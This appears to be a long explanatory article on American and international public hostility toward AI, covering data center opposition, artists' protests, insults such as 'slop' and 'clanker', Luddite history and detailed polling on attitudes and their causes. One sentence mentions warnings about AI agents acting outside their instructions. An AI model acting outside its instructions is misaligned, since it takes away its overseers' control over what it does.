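# Public hostility toward AI: how it forms, what it targets and whether its language changes opinion and policy

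## What anti-AI hostility is and how it developed

Anti-AI hostility is anger or contempt toward artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the companies that build them or the people who use them. It ranges from rude comments under an AI-generated picture to gunfire. It drew wide attention in 2022, when artists protested against image generators, and by the US midterm elections of November 2026 candidates were campaigning against AI data centers. Most research on the subject is American and dates from 2025 and 2026, so its findings may not apply elsewhere. But worry about AI extends beyond the United States. People in 25 countries are generally more concerned than excited about its effects on daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers*.

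The debate keeps returning to three questions: whether people dislike AI, whether hostile language made them dislike it, and whether the dislike or the language changed the law. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others.

### Concern, opposition and hostility

Concern is the worry about AI that people report in surveys. In a survey by the US pollster Pew, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next two decades, according to Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (2026). People who expect this are not necessarily angry at anyone, and may well use chatbots at work.

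Opposition is wanting a specific product, building or use stopped or limited. In Festus, Missouri, voters voted out every city council member up for reelection who had backed a nearby data center, according to The New Republic's *The AI Backlash Is an Opportunity for Democrats*.

Hostility in the strict sense also involves anger or contempt. In April 2026, an unknown attacker fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for an AI facility and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to The Week's *The data center backlash*.

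These attitudes overlap (the Indianapolis attacker presumably opposed the facility too), but a person can hold one without the others. Clayton Tucker, who won the November 2026 race for Texas agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared data centers would use up their dwindling water supplies (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026). A rancher with that fear has a reason to oppose a data center but may have no opinion of chatbots, while someone who insults chatbots for fun may never attend a planning meeting.

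Lumping them together can lead people to mistake the 71% for an angry majority, though the poll did not measure anger, or to treat the Indianapolis gunman as typical of people whose most drastic step was to vote out a council. The first mistake exaggerates public support for activists, and the second helps developers who want to avoid discussing water use.

Even firm opposition may have little effect on an election if voters care more about other issues. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Data centers featured heavily in 2026 campaign advertising, but ABC News notes that they were not among the top issues for most voters.

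### What people are angry at

Some of the anger is aimed at AI systems and their output, such as chatbots, delivery robots, and generated pictures and text, and some at AI companies and their leaders. In spring 2026, graduating students booed tech leaders who spoke hopefully of AI at commencement ceremonies, according to NPR's *Get with the times* (2026). People who use or promote AI are also targets, as are institutions that impose it on others, such as an employer that makes staff work with it or a website that fills its front page with generated images.

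The targets of toxic posts about AI depend heavily on the forum. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities, sorts toxic posts (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones, likely to make readers leave a discussion) by target. It finds that most toxic posts in general AI forums attack AI systems and companies. In forums that promote AI, and in the largest of those that oppose it, toxic posts most often attack people on the other side. A raw count of angry posts about AI therefore includes attacks on AI's critics as well as anti-AI posts.

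Data centers, which are buildings full of servers, storage devices and network equipment, are the target that matters most for politics. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, defines a "hyperscale" center as one with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some cover a million square feet or more. Computing equipment uses roughly half of the electricity, and cooling typically uses another 40%. A federal study cited in the briefing found that data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030, though other analysts think such projections are too high.

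Most data centers buy their power from the local utility, over the same lines as everyone else, so their neighbors have a stake in them regardless of what the servers compute. If the utility must build new plants and lines, somebody has to pay for them. Lawson and colleagues write that a central point of local debate is whether other customers' bills will rise.

Several commentators nonetheless see the fight over data centers as a fight over AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* describes the centers as the most visible form of AI and therefore a proxy for what citizens think of it, and The Week calls them a stand-in for anger at the big technology companies. This is plausible but hard to confirm from planning meeting records, because residents who complain about their electricity bills may be concerned only about the bills.

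### From artists' protests to election campaigns

Organized protest began with artists. In 2022 programs such as Midjourney, which turn a written description into an image, became good enough to compete with human work. Jason Allen, a video game designer in Colorado, spent roughly 80 hours on an entry made with Midjourney and won first place and $300 in the state fair's digital arts competition. After he explained online how he had made the picture, it went viral and drew attention he would not have wanted, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*.

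That December the dispute spread to ArtStation, a site where game, film and anime artists show their portfolios. Generated images had begun to appear on its homepage, and users protested by uploading a picture of a stop sign with the words "No To A.I. Images", which they posted thousands of times within a week. According to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*, they objected that the generators were built on stolen artistic labor and that a site they relied on for work should not support such tools. Moderators took the protest images down, and users put up more. By December 16 ArtStation had partly met their demand by adding a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to keep their work out of AI systems, but they had to tag each piece separately, and any untagged piece stayed available.

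New insults for AI and its output became popular in 2024 and 2025. "Slop", a derogatory word for AI-generated content that people see as low in effort, quality or meaning, spread from internet forums into the mainstream during 2024, and both Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose it as their word of the year for 2025. "Clanker", an insult for robots taken from science fiction, caught on in 2025 as a word for both robots and AI software. People who haven't lost work to AI can also use these words, out of frustration with fake photographs or automated phone lines.

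In 2026 the conflict shifted mainly to land, electricity and elections. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, about as many as in all of 2025. Brookings cites this count from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Part of the increase may be due to a building boom in which more projects were proposed, and the count does not show how many projects went ahead without being blocked or delayed. By November campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to AdImpact figures reported by ABC News.

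### The Luddites

Both sides of the argument over AI use the name "Luddite." The Luddites of 1811 to 1816 were skilled textile workers, mostly in the English Midlands and North, who broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. (Kevin Binfield includes the last episodes and ends the movement in April 1817.) They had specific grievances about threats to their wages, their jobs and the good name of their trades. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield 2004) explains that employers in Nottinghamshire were using wide knitting frames to make cheap material, which they cut and sewed into shoddy stockings, and were hiring workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. Weavers around Manchester feared that the steam loom would lower their wages, and workers in Yorkshire opposed a frame that mechanized the shearing of woolen cloth. Besides smashing frames, the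 Luddites sent petitions and bargained in local newspapers. A group of Yorkshire Luddites murdered the mill owner William Horsfall, and a proclamation of December 1811 threatened informers with death (The National Archives, *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*). The state sent troops and made machine breaking a capital crime, and 17 men were hanged after a special court at York sentenced them in January 1813.

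War had closed export markets and food was expensive, and these were bigger problems for the Luddites than machinery. Binfield argues that the machines were simply the most accessible target for their anger. The movement's decline supports this. It faded as the government lifted its trade restrictions, food prices eased and some employers made concessions on wages, though spies and soldiers also did much to end it. The modern claim that people fight data centers because they cannot get at AI itself is the same kind of argument.

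"Luddite" is now both an insult for an enemy of progress and a name people adopt to mean someone who asks whom a technology serves. David Friedberg, a tech investor and White House adviser, called the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea", and conservative commentators used the word against Senator Bernie Sanders over a proposed national halt to new AI data centers, as The Nation reports. The journalist Brian Merchant adopts the name, telling NPR that the real Luddites objected to technology "being used to exploit people", and so do students who have founded Luddite clubs on college campuses. Binfield rejects both uses, arguing that the word means little outside the conditions of its time, but Merchant's is much closer to what the stocking makers asked for.

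### Frames, and what it takes to show influence

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its aspects over others. For example, many Democrats in 2026 presented proposed data centers as a matter of electricity prices and the cost of living. Tucker talked to Texas ranchers about water. An industry association spoke of tax revenue and domestic manufacturing, and the Trump administration spoke of American competitiveness. All of these descriptions could be accurate, but a listener's opinion might still depend on which one came first or loudest. Even a one-word insult can frame an issue. Calling a picture "slop" makes its quality the issue and leaves aside, for instance, whether the artist consented.

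Did words of this kind turn people against AI? The timing is suggestive. "Slop" and "clanker" spread between 2024 and 2026, and over the same period the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71%. But two things can rise together for several reasons:

- The words changed minds.
- People who had already soured on AI went looking for words to express it.
- Something else drove both, such as layoffs, higher bills or the arrival of AI features in products that nobody had asked to change.
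- More people were talking about AI, so that there was more of every kind of talk, insults included.

A chart of the two trends looks the same in all four cases.

The cleanest way to separate them is to randomly assign what people read. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and give a random half a short article about "AI slop" and the other half the same article with the phrase "AI-generated images" instead. Afterwards, 56% of the first group and 50% of the second want a law that requires labels. Only the wording and chance could explain the difference, and with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points. The six-point gap would therefore be good evidence of a framing effect, which is a change in opinion caused by how something is presented.

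It would still not show that the word changed national opinion. If one American in ten encountered the word, and each reacted as the volunteers did, national opinion would shift by 0.6 points, far too little to explain a rise of seven. Repeated exposure might strengthen the effect or weaken it. Outside the laboratory, people also choose what they read, and those most likely to encounter an insult to AI may already be hostile to it.

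### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers every step from words to opinions to laws. The best surveys use probability samples, which choose respondents at random so that the results can stand for the population. They can establish how many people are worried and who they are, but they are much weaker on why. To investigate why, researchers check whether resentment is higher among, for example, people whose jobs are more exposed to AI. Such a link narrows the possible explanations but does not prove one. Studies of insults and slogans trace who uses a word, about what and in what spirit, which matters because many people say "clanker" as a joke. Counts of toxic posts show whom the angriest users attack, but people who join a forum to fight about AI do not represent the wider public. Lists of protests, boycotts and attacks include only events that a reporter or tracking project noticed.

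Experiments are the strongest evidence on whether a message changes opinion, though they usually measure the change within minutes, on people who have agreed to take part. Permits, ballots and statutes show what governments did, but attributing a decision to hostility also requires a reason to think that officials would have acted differently without it. Voters angry about a project can win an election without stopping the project. In Festus, the council members lost their seats and opponents of the data center went to court, but the project was still going ahead when The New Republic reported on the town.

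## Opinion surveys: how many people dislike AI, and how strongly

More Americans are negative about AI than positive, however pollsters ask. It is less certain how many are negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the figure at 39% of adults, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it at 55%. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser compared these two surveys with three others from the same year to see how much the wording matters.

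Roser used only probability samples. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers. Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used online panels whose members had been recruited at random, mostly by mail sent to randomly selected addresses. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and some members answer carelessly or dishonestly. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which a fifth of American adults under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. On Pew's own panel, only 3% of that age group gave the same answer. Careless answers distort small percentages the most. If 2% of the public thinks AI is extremely good for society, a modest number of respondents clicking at random could double or triple the measured share.

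The pollsters asked about different things. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Quinnipiac asked whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in "your day-to-day life". Gallup also asked about harm and good, but for society in general, and let people answer that the two are equal. Annenberg asked what AI's impact on the United States will be over the next 10 years and offered five answers, from very positive to very negative.

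| Survey (2026) | Adults | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 4–11 | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% | not offered | 34% |

The fifth survey, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and The Washington Post, is most useful for its extreme answers, discussed below.

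### The effect of a middle answer

Negative views of AI outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's figures and by about eight to five in Quinnipiac's. Both are accurate, but Pew offers a middle answer. Many people choose a middle answer when they can, including a larger share of those who would otherwise answer positively than of those who would otherwise answer negatively.

Two comparisons suggest that people who give a middle answer about AI are not mostly opponents. The first is between Gallup and Quinnipiac, which asked the most similar questions, less than two months apart. Gallup offered a middle answer, which 52% chose, and Quinnipiac did not. If that were the only difference, removing the middle answer would have moved 16 of those 52 points to "more harm" and 25 to "more good", and left 11 with no opinion, so the middle group would lean slightly toward AI. Quinnipiac also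 asked about daily life and used live interviewers, but a poll that asked the same people both kinds of question gives a similar picture. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters for NBC News, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, leaving 28% who did neither. When the same voters weighed costs against benefits, 57% said the costs were greater and 34% said the benefits were, an increase of 11 points on the negative side and 8 on the positive.

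Some people in the middle are probably torn, and others are indifferent. When Quinnipiac asked Americans about concern and excitement in separate questions, 80% said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35% said they were at least somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both.

In contrast to the other polls, Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that rates the conduct of companies, found in January that 66% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous fall. The reason for this figure is unclear. A choice between "net positive" and "net negative" would push undecided people to pick a side, but Quinnipiac's respondents faced much the same choice and only 34% of them chose the positive one.

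### The trend since 2021

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021. The table gives the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
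| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Over the same years, the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. The comparison with 2021 is slightly inexact because that year Pew began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", as Roser points out.

Almost the whole rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new. "Slop" became mainstream in 2024 and "clanker" in 2025, so neither word can explain the rise. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so it did not increase overall while the words were spreading. If the insults did turn people against AI, something else must have improved its reputation over the same period.

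The timing fits better for adults under 30, among whom concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, as the insults caught on. The national figure stayed level because concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. If hostile language did change general attitudes, the effect would most likely appear among young adults, though they also had many other reasons to turn against AI in those years.

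Other pollsters found more movement. In Gallup's surveys, the share who saw more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, stayed there in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's, it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion, since their share fell from 18% to 11% while the positive share fell by only four points. The rise then stopped, with the negative share at 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* release (2026), from September. Annenberg also found no significant change between early spring and summer, even as opposition to local data centers rose sharply. Attitudes probably worsened between 2025 and early 2026, but on Gallup's and Pew's measures they only returned to about their 2023 level.

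### How much of the negativity is intense

In the Annenberg survey, 21% of adults expected AI's effect on the country to be "very negative", slightly more than half of the 39% who expected harm, while 8% chose "very positive". Ipsos used a harsher phrase when it questioned 2,545 adults in October 2026, and the share was slightly lower. According to Roser, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% an "extremely good" one. So roughly one American adult in five or six, around 50 million people, gives AI the worst rating available. That is far more people than have ever joined a protest against AI, and between two and a half and eight times as many as give it the best rating.

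Concern about AI is a poor measure of dislike, and counting people who are "very concerned" would give a much higher figure, 38% in Quinnipiac's March survey. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, yet this group was also more likely than Americans overall to expect AI to do more good than harm in their own lives (40% against 34%).

None of these questions mentions anger. A calm person who has read a worrying book could choose "extremely bad", while someone who is furious, but only about generated art, might choose "somewhat negative". One in five is therefore a rough estimate of how many people hold strongly negative views, and a less reliable one of how many are hostile.

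Few people seem to dislike AI in all its uses. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life over the next 10 years, covering seven in its spring survey and six in the summer. Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit than harm (57% to 16%). For personal privacy and data security, 69% expected harm and 6% a benefit. The figures were 61% and 11% for children's safety online, and 58% and 12% for jobs. Opinion was closer on education, where 40% expected harm and 29% a benefit, and on the creative arts, where organized protest began (43% and 22%). Wording matters even on medicine. When Quinnipiac asked about health care rather than research, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good.

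### Being concerned about a danger and expecting it

In September 2026, after a run of warnings about AI agents acting outside their instructions, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair if any chance above zero counts as a risk, but the answers don't show how likely people think the threat is. People can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, as most people who insure their houses against fire are.

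Asking about likelihood produces a much smaller number. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. A blunter question about concern also produces a lower figure. In a YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and only 14% were very concerned. The samples and dates differ, so wording doesn't fully explain the gaps. Still, 27% is the better estimate of how many people expect AI to cause human extinction.

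### Party and age

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats for several years, but Democrats are now more worried. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In Pew's newest party figures, from September 2026, the shares were 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans, as Roser reports. The gap between the parties shifted by about 22 points in three years, while the national share who were more concerned than excited did not change.

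YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the same divergence on a more extreme fear. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share among conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the percentages themselves may be somewhat off, but a consistent bias would mostly cancel out in a comparison between years.

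The parties differ more in intensity than in overall concern. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats and only 28% of Republicans were very concerned. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April for their overall view of AI, 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable view and 53% of Republicans had a favorable one. One likely reason for this split is President Trump's support for the industry, which gives Republicans a partisan reason to like AI and Democrats one to dislike it. The parties are closer on some questions. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which concern about AI's effect on jobs was bipartisan and people had little confidence in either party to manage the technology.

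Whether young people are the most negative age group depends on the question. They were in Annenberg's survey, where 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country, against 30% of those 65 and over. The young were also twice as likely to answer "very negative" (30% against 14%). In Pew's survey, however, the oldest group was the most concerned, at 59%. In Quinnipiac's, members of Generation Z, born from 1997 on, were just as likely as everyone else to expect more harm than good (55%). Perhaps many older people find AI unsettling without expecting it to harm the country much.

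The evidence that young adults have become more negative about AI is stronger than the evidence on how they compare with other age groups. Like Pew, Gallup found a steep rise in the share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good in AI, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Most of them use chatbots, as McClain and Park note, so they have not simply avoided the technology. In the general population, though, frequent users are less negative than people who never use AI, and any explanation of resentment has to account for this pattern.

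Opinion also differs by sex and income. In Quinnipiac's survey, women were more likely than men to expect harm in their daily lives (61% against 49%). Among people in households earning more than $200,000 a year, 52% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac also broke down the answers by party, age, education, job type and knowledge of AI, and found no other group that was optimistic on balance.

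### Attitudes to AI companies

Pollsters ask about AI companies separately because people can like a tool and distrust its maker. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. Six months earlier, Quinnipiac had asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. Five percent said yes, 47% said no and 46% didn't know enough to say.

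The 45% with no trust is more than double the share who rated AI itself "extremely bad". Having no trust in an executive is a milder judgment than calling a technology "extremely bad", so the gap doesn't show that the industry is more unpopular than its product. Many Americans would also say they have no trust in politicians or bankers, so low trust in AI companies may partly reflect low trust in powerful people generally.

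Gallup asks about a broader group, all businesses that use AI. Bentley-Gallup (2025) reported that the share of Americans who trusted these businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose 10 points between 2023 and 2025, to 31%. That share slipped to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all grew from 29% to 41%.

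The partisan split extends to AI companies. The Washington Times reported in May 2026, citing the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, that Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies roughly the same way in 2024, but that two years later Democrats had almost nothing favorable to say about them. In Britain, YouGov found in the fall of 2026 that three in five people were not fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

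### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. A median of 34% were more concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the United States and Italy tied for the largest share of people who were more concerned, at about 50%, while South Korea (16%) and India (19%) had the smallest.

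Two larger surveys followed in September 2026, each covering 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37. Pew found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth, as reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and colleagues, 2026). The two findings are compatible because someone can be hopeful about AI as a whole and pessimistic about its effect on employment.

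In both surveys, worry is concentrated in rich countries. Silver and colleagues found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) ranks the United States third for pessimism about jobs. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to be more fearful about the future. Within the United States, however, frequent users are less negative, so the pattern across countries does not mean that using AI makes people afraid of it. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including how much well-paid office work their people stand to lose.

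Public opinion in Britain resembles that in the United States. King's College London surveyed more than 4,500 people in Britain, including students, employers and members of the public, and seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI. The public was watching AI's growth "with more fear than excitement", according to a statement quoted in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026).

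National averages are a poor guide to individuals, however. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzed answers from 29 countries in 2024 about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. Even sizable gaps between countries can produce a share this small. Suppose half of all people worry about something, and the typical country is 12 points above or below that average. Squaring the gap gives 0.0144, and the total variation in an evenly split yes-or-no answer is 0.25, so differences between countries would account for just under 6%. A gap between 38% in one country and 62% in another is large enough to matter in an election, but 38% of people in each country would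 still disagree with the majority.

### Salience

Very few voters rank AI among their most important issues. In Jain's poll of early summer 2026, 6% named it as one of their top two. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make little difference. Of all respondents, 27% held that belief, and about 2% both held it and named AI as a top-two issue. That means roughly 7% of believers named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the whole difference.

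Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. With only two choices, a person who fears losing a job to AI might well name the economy, and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills might name the cost of living. Many also see AI as a danger mainly to other people. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete.

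The 6% figure dates from before the fall campaign, so it cannot show whether the advertisements about data centers made AI matter more to voters. Data centers were still not a top issue for most voters in November. Someone can also care strongly about a data center planned next door without ever thinking of AI as a national issue, and that concern may decide their vote in a town council race.

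## Tests of explanations: why resentment grows

Resentment of AI has no single cause. Fear for jobs is among the most widespread complaints, and Republicans and Democrats share it. Trust in businesses that use AI has risen and fallen with opinion of AI. A minority object on moral grounds and say no benefit would change their minds. People who never use AI are more negative than those who use it daily. But unfamiliarity can't explain why resentment has grown, because Americans use AI far more than they did in 2023. Many commentators also say people resent having AI forced on them, which is plausible but has little direct evidence.

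Each explanation makes one prediction about who resents AI most and another about what should have changed as resentment grew.

| Explanation | Who should be most negative | What should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to work and income | People whose jobs AI could do | More people expect AI to cost jobs |
| Unfamiliarity | People who have never used AI | Fewer people use it |
| Imposition | People whose employers, schools or software leave them no choice | More institutions require it |
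| Distrust | People who think companies and elites serve only themselves | Trust has fallen |
| Moral objection | People who think some uses of AI are wrong in themselves | More people see AI as a moral issue |

### Threat to work and income

Americans have become gloomier about AI's effect on jobs, as this explanation predicts. Jobs also rank near the top of people's complaints. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports web surveys for a climate coalition on how people expect AI to affect 14 areas. The number of jobs in the country had a net score (positive answers minus negative ones) of -49. Only data privacy scored lower, at -50. Electric bills, a main theme of the campaign against data centers, scored -20.

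People feared losing their jobs to AI before ChatGPT was released. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2018 British survey in which 29% of respondents said they would avoid AI because it might take their jobs. The review also describes a study in which people who saw AI as a threat to employment viewed it more negatively.

Correlations of this kind are weak evidence, since someone who dislikes AI for any reason may readily agree that it destroys jobs. Personal risk is a better test, and the explanation does less well on it. Quinnipiac found that far more Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities in general than worry about their own jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 6,224 people in several countries, measures personal and societal threat separately. Its personal index covers the respondent's own job and industry, while its societal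 index covers national employment, the economy, politics and the country generally. If people resented AI only because it threatened their own pay, most of those who expect job losses would have no reason to resent it. Many may instead fear for their children or their towns, or expect mass unemployment to hurt everyone.

Income and occupation offer mixed evidence that fear of losing work drives resentment. The richest households, which can best afford to lose work, were the only optimistic group in Quinnipiac's survey. But no type of job stood out as optimistic, even though chatbots can do far more of an accountant's work than a roofer's.

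### Unfamiliarity, and why users are less negative

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the United States negatively. The share was 40% among light users and 29% among those who had used it many times or almost every day. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI did not predict their outlook once the researchers controlled for AI use.

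So far, resentment has not faded as more people have tried AI. Half of American adults now use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023, according to Pew figures in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Yet Pew's measure of concern is no lower than it was then. In YouGov's polling, negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, as reported in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Countries with higher adoption also tend to have more negative views, according to the MIT Technology Review article.

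Users are less negative about AI than nonusers, but attitudes have become more negative as use has spread, and they are more negative in countries with more users. These findings can all be true, even though they look contradictory.

AI use and hostility toward AI can both rise over time, while users remain much less negative than nonusers, even if using AI has no effect on anyone's opinion. This can happen if people who like AI adopt it first. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 30 use AI. Six of them are negative about it (20%), as are 34 of the 70 nonusers (49%). Over the next few years, 30 more people start using AI, 10 of whom are negative. Higher electricity bills also turn another 10 residents against AI, six of them users. The town now has 60 users, of whom 22 are negative (37%), and 40 nonusers, of whom 28 are negative (70%). Use has doubled, and the number of negative residents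 has risen from 40 to 50.

The same can happen even if using AI improves people's opinion of it. The largest gap in the Annenberg survey is 25 points. If that whole gap were an effect of use, turning a quarter of the population from nonusers into heavy users would lower the national negative share by about six points. A general rise in negative opinion of more than six points would outweigh that effect.

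Differences between countries work in a similar way. Suppose that 60% of people in a rich country and 20% in a poor one use AI. In the rich country, 40% of users and 60% of nonusers are worried. In the poor country, the figures are 15% and 30%. Users are calmer than nonusers in both places, but overall worry is 48% in the rich country and 27% in the poor one. The gap between the countries comes from something else about rich countries, such as the amount of office work at stake.

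It is uncertain whether using AI improves people's opinion of it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which includes an analysis of Pew data, notes that a one-time survey can't show whether use changes attitudes or attitudes change use. Studies that test the same people more than once are better at separating the two, and one suggests that attitudes do affect use. De Mello and colleagues, in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people with stronger moral objections to AI were more reluctant to use it when tested again up to 573 days later.

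*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 people over more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose while both their positive and their negative attitudes toward it weakened. A group of 114 can't represent a country, and dependence is not the same as familiarity. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that people will come to like AI as they get used to it.

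Using a chatbot seems to have almost no effect on opinions of data centers, whatever its effect on opinions of AI. Annenberg found that 64% of nonusers opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 60% of light users and 60% of heavy users. People's initial use of AI also did not predict whether they would later oppose a data center.

### Having AI imposed

According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, MIT Technology Review believes that people who use AI but say they dislike it are frustrated less with the technology than with companies' efforts to push it into every part of life. On this view, a person can happily use a chatbot at home and resent the one that replaced her bank's telephone staff. This is the magazine's interpretation of the polls, which did not test it.

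Some survey answers suggest that people want more say. In a poll by The Economist and YouGov, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too fast, according to Axios. Blue Rose Research found that 69% of people agreed that decisions about AI should not be left to a small group of private technology companies, while 17% disagreed. It also showed people random pairs of concerns about data centers and asked which was worse. They picked approval "without meaningful input from local residents" 58% of the time when it was one of the two, compared with 50% for an average concern. Higher utility costs ranked first, at 64%.

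Protesters in Box Elder County, Utah, made the same complaint in 2026. Hundreds gathered after officials approved the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data center, and said there had not been adequate consultation (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

A proper test of whether being forced to use AI causes resentment would compare people who chose to use it with people who had to. Annenberg's measure of use doesn't separate these groups, so an employee ordered to use a chatbot counts the same as an enthusiast. The heaviest users are the least negative, which doesn't fit the explanation well. Either few of them feel coerced, or coercion matters less than commentators suppose. The people who feel most imposed upon may also be those who avoid AI but keep meeting it in search results and customer service lines.

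### Distrust of companies and elites

In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses that use AI rose between 2023 and 2025, while the share of people who saw more harm than good in AI fell. Both trends reversed in 2026, more sharply among adults under 30. The distrust explanation predicts this pattern, although both questions may measure the same general mood.

A broader version of the explanation is that people resent AI because they think the whole system is rigged. In December 2025 Blue Rose Research asked 6,260 people whether things in America are rigged for the elite or mostly fair. Sixty-four percent chose rigged and 26% chose mostly fair. The firm concludes that this climate is "supercharging" fears about who will benefit from AI. But it did not report whether the people who think the system is rigged are the ones who dislike AI.

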